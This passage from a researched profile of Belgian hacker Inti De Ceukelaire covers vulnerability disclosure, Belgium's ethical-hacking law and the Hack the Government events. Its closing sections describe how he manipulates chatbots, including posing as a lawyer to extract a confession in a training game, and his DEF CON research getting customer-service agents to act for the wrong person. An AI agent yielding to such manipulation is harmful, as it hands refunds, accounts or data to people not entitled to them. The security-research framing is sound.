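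The file could contain a person's name, date of birth, gender, language and profile picture, depending on which quizzes they had taken. Fortune (2018) reported that it also supplied a token, a digital key that gave access to the person's posts, photos and friends for up to two months. Deleting the app did not end the exposure. De Ceukelaire estimated that the data had been exposed since at least late 2016 (Engadget, 2018).

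Most headlines put the number of people exposed at 120 million, which was how many people used NameTests each month. The Hacker News (2018) more carefully wrote "up to" 120 million. De Ceukelaire said he did not know how many people had given the app their data since its launch in 2015. He also pointed out, in a passage that Privacy Rights Clearinghouse quotes, that an attacker could collect data only from people who visited the attacker's own website. There may have been no actual victims. According to BGR, NameTests said nobody had abused the flaw, but this claim comes from the company responsible for it.

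De Ceukelaire published his account in late June, about nine weeks after reporting the flaw, which had by then been fixed through Facebook's programme. Fortune and BGR both criticised Facebook for taking weeks to deal with it. Even so, the programme had given him an invitation to report and a contact, and he got the flaw fixed without a prank.

### Paying people to lock their accounts

In 2019, De Ceukelaire and others encouraged people to secure their profiles with two-factor authentication by donating to charity each time someone did. Computable mentioned the campaign when it named him IT Person of the Year, but did not name the campaign or the charity. It also did not report how much was raised or how many people took part, so there is no way to judge how well the campaign worked.

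He has continued to promote two-factor authentication, and a Belgian government campaign for it quotes him on how frustrating it is for a hacker to crack a password and then run into a second lock (News.belgium, 2024). He also built a website, Ben ik erbij ("Am I in it?"), where Belgians could check whether their phone number had leaked, according to the Brussels university VUB.

### Pranks as disclosure

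De Ceukelaire defended the Vatican prank as full disclosure, the practice of making a flaw public when its owner will not fix it. He told The Next Web that he would never do this to an owner who had shown interest in fixing the flaw. He told Crux that nobody was really to blame for having the flaw, because internet security is "really hard", but he blamed the Vatican for ignoring him afterwards.

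The timing supports him. By his account, nine emails over several weeks achieved at most a partial change, while one tweet brought a fix within hours. But the tweet also included a joke, and publicity alone might have been enough. Posting a screenshot of the usual harmless pop-up window would have demonstrated the same flaw without attributing a fake statement to the Pope, though far fewer people would have noticed.

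The prank was also risky because The Next Web's article appeared while the flaw was still open. For a few hours, a reader with some technical knowledge could have looked for the flaw and used it to write a more believable announcement. De Ceukelaire limited the danger of his own version by making it absurd and leaving the normal site alone, but he could not control what other people wrote.

The Vatican never gave De Ceukelaire permission. He told Crux that he "didn't really perform any illegal hacking", but that was his own assessment. He seems to judge a hack more by whether it does harm or brings personal gain than by whether the owner agreed to it. SecurityWeek reports that he once fell short of that standard at school. After missing an online deadline by three seconds, he broke into the system and moved his submission time back by that much. He then reported himself, and his teachers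 let the new time stand.

Few people seem to have objected publicly to the Vatican prank. The Next Web called it "sophomoric" in an otherwise friendly article. Even New Oxford Review, a Catholic magazine, ran the story under the heading "The Helpful Hacker" in *The News You May Have Missed*.

The Trump stunt is harder to defend as disclosure. No owner had ignored a warning, and no single fix could have solved the problem, because the same trick worked with every expired domain in every old tweet. The publicity attracted imitators, and Barth noted that other people were soon buying more of the domains in Trump's tweets. Seven years later, De Ceukelaire could still buy hundreds of abandoned domains, this time ones that had belonged to hospitals and public bodies. His research report on those domains, which involved no stunt, led the Belgian authorities to act.

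## His case for legal hacking and his work on AI systems

De Ceukelaire says he has a criminal record for hacking. He told SecurityWeek that "ten years ago" he reported a very serious vulnerability to a large organisation and asked it to thank him and fix the flaw. The organisation reported him to the authorities instead. The court found him guilty because he could hardly have discovered the flaw without hacking, but the judge accepted that his motive was pure and did not punish him.

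According to the interview, he had been at Intigriti for seven years, which dates the interview to around 2025 and his report to the organisation to around 2015, when he was about twenty. He hasn't named the court or the organisation, and there seems to be no public judgment or press report from the time. Teiss' *Belgium leads the way with new legal framework protecting ethical hackers* mentioned in February 2023 that he had faced legal action over a flaw in a Belgian company. This is consistent with his account, but he was probably the source for it too.

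He thinks the organisation saw him as a hacker, and therefore a criminal, because he had got into its system. He doesn't believe it wanted to silence him. Belgian law treated hackers in much the same way. Falot's *Criminal liability of ethical hackers in the EU*, a comparison that predates the Belgian reform, recorded the justice department's position that all hacking was unlawful, even with good intentions. Belgian prosecutors had no policy of sparing well-meaning hackers, whereas German prosecutors could act only if the victim complained.

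### What Belgian law has allowed since 2023

On 15 February 2023, Belgium began to protect people who look for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025), the protection is now part of the Belgian law that implements NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive, and that took effect in October 2024. A hacker who meets the conditions has a defence against charges such as unauthorised access, copying data and intercepting communications. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium explains that this applies even if the organisation has no disclosure policy or bounty programme.

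The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium last updated its explanation of the conditions in August 2025:

- The hacker does only what is necessary to show that the flaw exists. Malware, phishing, password guessing and attacks that knock a service offline will usually go too far.
- The hacker has no intent to defraud or harm anyone, and does not ask for money unless the organisation agreed to a reward beforehand.
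- The hacker sends a short notice to both the organisation and the Centre within 24 hours of the discovery, and a full report within 72 hours.
- The hacker does not publish details that identify the organisation or the flaw without the Centre's consent. If the Centre has not decided 90 days after a formal request, the hacker may assume that it has no objection.
- For the intelligence services, the defence ministry, the police, the judicial authorities, major nuclear sites and a few other bodies, the hacker needs a written agreement before starting.

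PortSwigger's *Belgium launches nationwide safe harbor for ethical hackers* summarised the original conditions as requiring a report "as soon as possible", so the fixed deadlines appear to have been added later. The deadlines start to run only once the hacker has had a reasonable time to check the finding.

The Centre reviews whether a hacker has met the conditions, but only the judicial authorities can decide, so even a careful hacker may have to explain himself to a prosecutor. The law also gives no protection abroad. Much of De Ceukelaire's best-known work concerned foreign organisations, and his Vatican prank would have broken the rule on publication regardless of where the server was. He told the Cyber Security Coalition that a fluorescent vest or a ladder will always get a hacker into a building. However, the law does not excuse burglary, and the Centre lists social engineering among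 the methods that may go too far. Whether the law would have protected him in court depends on facts he has not made public, such as how far he went into the system.

The rule on publication has a drawback. At a hacker camp in August 2025, one of the initiators of the Dutch disclosure policy described noticing a flaw in a website, after which a foreign government threatened to withdraw permission to discuss even an abstract class of vulnerability, according to WHY2025's *Reporting vulnerabilities in Belgium* (2025). The Centre's rules let researchers discuss types of flaw in general terms, so the two sides may have disagreed about what counts as general, but only the speaker's side is public. The objection still has force because, in ordinary coordinated disclosure, an owner who does nothing knows that the hacker may eventually publish. De Ceukelaire used that pressure on the Vatican, but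 in Belgium a government agency can remove it.

De Ceukelaire doesn't seem to have objected to this. He calls the Belgian laws "progressive" and wants every country to adopt them. In 2023 he told PortSwigger that he hoped they would have the effect of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and in practice force companies to adopt disclosure policies. He said hackers were mostly improving companies that already listened, and that companies that had never dealt with a hacker would be more interesting.

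In an earlier talk, which Computable covered, De Ceukelaire described how someone he knew mistyped an invoice number in a web address and saw another customer's invoice, including their personal details. It took eleven days to reach the right person at the company. He advised companies to publish a contact address, what hackers are allowed to do, what they will be paid, if anything, and how soon they can expect an answer. He said a free tool called security.txt makes this a five-minute job.

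### Hack the Government

In November 2024, the Belgian government invited selected professionals and students to spend two weeks attacking the systems of four federal bodies, including the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium. The Centre's *Belgian Federal Government invites Ethical Hackers for First-Ever 'Hack the Government' Event* (2024) names Intigriti as its close partner and quotes De Ceukelaire calling the event "a landmark moment for Belgium". The winner received a training course worth over €10,000, and a joke award went to whoever submitted the most duplicate reports.

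According to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Final event of #HTG2025 celebrates Belgium’s Ethical Hackers* (2025), the participants produced 84 unique reports, and the agencies fixed all the flaws shortly afterwards. Most involved cross-site scripting, a textbook flaw that De Ceukelaire had stopped looking for long before. One previously unknown vulnerability drew international attention.

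In 2025, 71 people took part, 39 of them professionals and 32 students. By the morning of the closing event they had submitted 266 reports, and the Centre had so far validated 74 as unique. The targets now included the police and the military, which hackers may not legally test without a prior agreement. The third edition, in November 2026, had 77 participants and 12 target systems. It lasted one week instead of two but produced almost twice as many reported vulnerabilities, according to Aktualności.BE's *Etyczni hakerzy włamali się do 12 stron federalnych instytucji* (2026), which drew on the newspaper La Libre Belgique.

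"We organise a day with the Center for Cybersecurity," De Ceukelaire told Computing, but his personal role is unclear. His employer, Intigriti, helped run the first edition. In 2025 the Centre's staff handled the reports, and its announcement of the final event does not mention Intigriti. He also said that anyone could bring a laptop, but the Centre selects the participants and requires them to accept its rules.

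His claim that attitudes have changed is better supported. He said that five years earlier everybody would have gone crazy over so many vulnerabilities in government systems, but that people now considered finding them a good thing. He also said Prime Minister Alexander De Croo thought the first edition was so cool that he wanted to hand out the awards himself, and the official announcement confirms that De Croo was to present the main one. But all the participants had permission, so the event doesn't show how the law treats hackers without it.

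### Hackers, schools and breach reports

De Ceukelaire dislikes the term "ethical hacker" partly because it implies that hackers who commit no crimes have to justify themselves. Some drivers cause accidents, he told SecurityWeek, but nobody concludes that drivers are criminals. He would call the criminals "malicious hackers" and the rest "hackers". He is reluctant to judge even hackers who work for hostile governments, because they believe they are doing the right thing. They may never be welcome in his community, he said, but he can respect their skill and learn from it.

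His other comparison, with pharmacists, is weaker than it sounds. The state has already checked a pharmacist's training and issued a licence, so nobody asks whether the pharmacist is ethical. A company that gets an email from an unknown hacker has no similar check to rely on. A published disclosure policy helps more than a change of vocabulary because it lets both sides judge the hacker by what he did.

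He also wants schools to teach the basics of hacking so that pupils learn to recognise fraud, future developers write safer code, and more people notice and report weaknesses. He doesn't think hacking takes a technical mind. He told Computable that two of the best hackers he knows are a former accountant and a former taxi driver, and he advises companies to let staff from finance or human resources look at their software.

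These benefits are plausible, but he also predicts that cybercrime would "drop dramatically" because good people would outnumber malicious ones. They surely do already, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, so outnumbering malicious people does not by itself ensure that cybercrime falls. People without guidance can also misuse their skills. NPO Radio 1's *Jonge hackers krijgen een tweede kans om hun talent goed te gebruiken* describes young Dutch hackers who start with mischief, such as hacking the school website, and soon end up in crime.

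De Ceukelaire's answer to that is recognition. He asked Computing's readers to imagine being eighteen, finding a bug in a government system and getting an award from the prime minister. National figures so far show no drop in attacks. Belgian incident reports rose from 372 in 2024 to 556 in 2025, and to 588 in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian businesses report more cyber incidents in nine months* (2026). These figures don't show that his approach has failed, because a yearly event with a few dozen hackers could hardly affect national totals, and companies may also have become more willing to report.

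His third proposal is to give every user the right to a full technical report on how a breach happened, without names or finger-pointing. Companies now tend to pay the fine and move on, he says, and other companies learn nothing. A public report would also hurt a careless company's reputation, so companies might take more care beforehand. Computing noted that Britain's planned cybersecurity law requires incident reports only from essential services and their critical suppliers.

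This is probably his best idea of the three, though the timing needs care. If other companies have the same flaw, a detailed report also shows attackers how to exploit it, a problem he faced when he published the Ticket Trick. And a company that fears for its reputation has a reason to hide a breach, so someone would need to enforce the duty.

### Does crime still pay?

De Ceukelaire told SecurityWeek that ten years earlier, hackers were almost always committing a crime, whatever their motives, because there was no legal way to do the work. He believes that bug bounties have changed this, and that hackers in Western societies now have "no reason" to choose crime. Legal hacking, he said, carries no risk, pays as well or better, and gives them the satisfaction of improving things.

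The point about risk holds for hackers who follow the rules of a bounty programme. Outside such a programme, the risk depends on the country. In 2023 Valéry Vander Geeten, a lawyer at the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, told PortSwigger that France and Slovakia did not offer full legal protection and that Lithuania's protection covered only critical infrastructure. The Netherlands relied on prosecutors' statements that they would not pursue ethical hackers. Vander Geeten was promoting Belgium's own law, and other countries were preparing theirs, so this account may now be incomplete.

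*Jurisprudentie en Praktijkvoorbeelden CVD* (2020), a review by the Dutch public prosecution service (Openbaar Ministerie), describes a hacker who exposed a real weakness at a hospital but also searched the medical records for a well-known person. The court convicted him because the search was unnecessary. The prosecutors conceded that hackers find it hard to judge what is proportionate and often have to decide quickly. Belgium's law would not have protected him, since it also requires hackers to do only what is necessary.

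De Ceukelaire gave SecurityWeek no figures to support the claim about pay. An average would be of little use anyway, because a hacker who reports a bug that someone else has already reported usually earns nothing, while extortion can bring in large sums at once. Legal work doesn't always keep people out of crime. In November 2023 an Amsterdam court sentenced a 21-year-old to four years in prison, one of them suspended, for hacking and extorting companies, among other crimes. PONT Data&Privacy's *Dutch hacker gets four years for data theft* (2023) calls him a "white hat by day, black hat by night". He had once helped others to stay on the right path, according to NPO Radio 1's *Podcast De Dag*. When Computable asked De Ceukelaire in 2023 about a Dutch case, probably this one, he called it an absolute exception.

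Dutch police arrested the man again in September 2026 as part of an investigation into the hacking group ShinyHunters. He is only a suspect, and the group denies any link with him, as Monterie (2026) reported in *ShinyHunters ontkent band met gearresteerde hacker Van der S*. In the same NPO podcast, another Dutch hacker described the shady offers he received after news of his break-in at a public broadcaster spread.

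De Ceukelaire's claim is too strong. A talented young hacker in Western Europe now has a legal way to earn money that hardly existed when De Ceukelaire began. That must keep some people from hacking illegally, but money, status and bad company can still draw others into it.

He also has a commercial interest in this argument. Intigriti sells the legal path he recommends, advises companies on disclosure policies, and is a founding member of the Hacker Policy Council, according to Fortinet's *Inti De Ceukelaire*. Every company that starts accepting reports from hackers is a possible customer. But his position doesn't entirely serve his employer, because the Belgian law gives hackers some of the legal safety of a platform for free. His own criminal conviction, if it happened as he describes, would be reason enough for him to hold this position.

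### Manipulating people and chatbots

In February 2023 De Ceukelaire told Teiss that the security industry was overhyping AI. He said it was good at detecting patterns but struggled when they kept changing, and that it was easy to fool. He expected the exposure of this hype to be one of the year's big trends. His doubts about AI's abilities have aged badly, since hackers now earn bounties with it. How to fool AI became a subject of his own research, and by the end of 2023 he was telling the Cyber Security Coalition that it took language skills as well as creative thinking.

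He spoke on the subject to students and researchers in May 2025 at Howest, a college in Flanders. *How Inti De Ceukelaire changed how I view AI* (2025), a blog post by someone in the audience, describes how he walked in to an instrumental version of the song "Blue" and explained that more people would now say blue if he asked for their favourite colour. He argued that a chatbot similarly produces likely answers, and that small hints in the text it has processed can change which answer is likely.

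He then had the audience question a chatbot that played a murder suspect. They had to get a PIN code, a password and a confession out of it. They got the first two with some help from him, but ran out of time for the third. He told them they could have got the confession by posing as the suspect's lawyer, who would need the facts to build a defence.

He had designed the game for the audience to win, so it does not show how often such tricks work on a real company's system. The comparison with people is also limited, because a chatbot has no guilt or fear of prison to exploit, although text that appeals to those feelings can still affect its answers. But the game showed why someone with no knowledge of code might succeed where a programmer fails. He also showed how stickers on a stop sign could make an image-recognition system mistake it for another sign, which has little to do with persuasion.

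In November 2025 he gave a session called "Artifhacking Intelligence" to doctoral researchers at Hasselt University. According to the university's *PhD Reflect and Connect*, it covered how people can manipulate AI systems and why researchers need to understand them.

### Two forecasts

An AI agent can do more harm than a chatbot that gives away an invented PIN code, because it can take actions as well as answer questions. De Ceukelaire told Computing that in 2026 or 2027, depending on how fast companies adopted agents, ordinary users might talk them into refunding an airline ticket, giving away gift cards or deleting a profile, possibly someone else's. He had tested many models and found them "still very prone to manipulation techniques", some of which would be familiar to the parents of a toddler. He wondered whether manipulating an agent would still be hacking if anyone could do it in plain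 language.

His own research soon supported part of this. In an August 2026 talk at DEF CON, he showed that outsiders could get customer-service agents to act for the wrong person. The work, described in *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026), earned over $50,000 in bounties and led him to conclude that human review alone does not make such agents safe. It is less clear whether ordinary customers are doing the same. Nobody seems to have counted how many have talked an agent into a refund they weren't owed, and companies have little reason to publicise such cases.

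AI has also lowered the barrier in another way. *Egy amatőr hacker 1,2 millió belga lakos adatait lopta el AI segítségével* (Fődi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 an amateur used AI to steal the data of 1.2 million people in Belgium and broke into the servers of several municipalities. De Ceukelaire's forecast, however, was about AI as the target of attacks.

He also expected that as AI took over routine testing, hackers would spend more time on neglected techniques from the 1990s and on business logic flaws, which require knowledge of how a company works to find. He calls this context-aware hacking, and prepares for it by reading a company's documentation until he can predict its mistakes.

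Intigriti's founder agrees. Jans (2026) wrote in *CEO insights* that AI will take over the search for known types of flaw and leave business logic, attacks that combine several systems, and entirely new methods to humans. He considered AI good at reading source code but far weaker at handling unexpected events in a running system. That may well have been true in May 2026, but his company's business depends on customers believing they still need human hackers.

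Intigriti's own newsletter gives a more mixed picture. In *Bug Bytes #237* (2026), Ayoub lists a hacker who earned $500,000 from Google with the help of AI, and a code-review tool from the chip designer Arm that uses language models to find logic and design flaws. In Arm's internal benchmark, the tool flagged nearly all the vulnerabilities that traditional scanners missed. OpenAI's coding agent Codex also helped uncover an attack on a web standard that the original reviewers had overlooked 14 years earlier. Flaws in old standards are De Ceukelaire's speciality. The same issue lists a $2,000 bounty for a pricing flaw in an online shop, so hackers are still finding business logic flaws, whether or not they use AI.

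De Ceukelaire was right that automation would take over routine work, but work on business logic is not safe from it either. The hacker who earned $500,000 did so by working with AI. A language model can even do in minutes the slow reading that he regards as his advantage, although someone still has to decide which company's manual is worth reading and what would count as a mistake in it.
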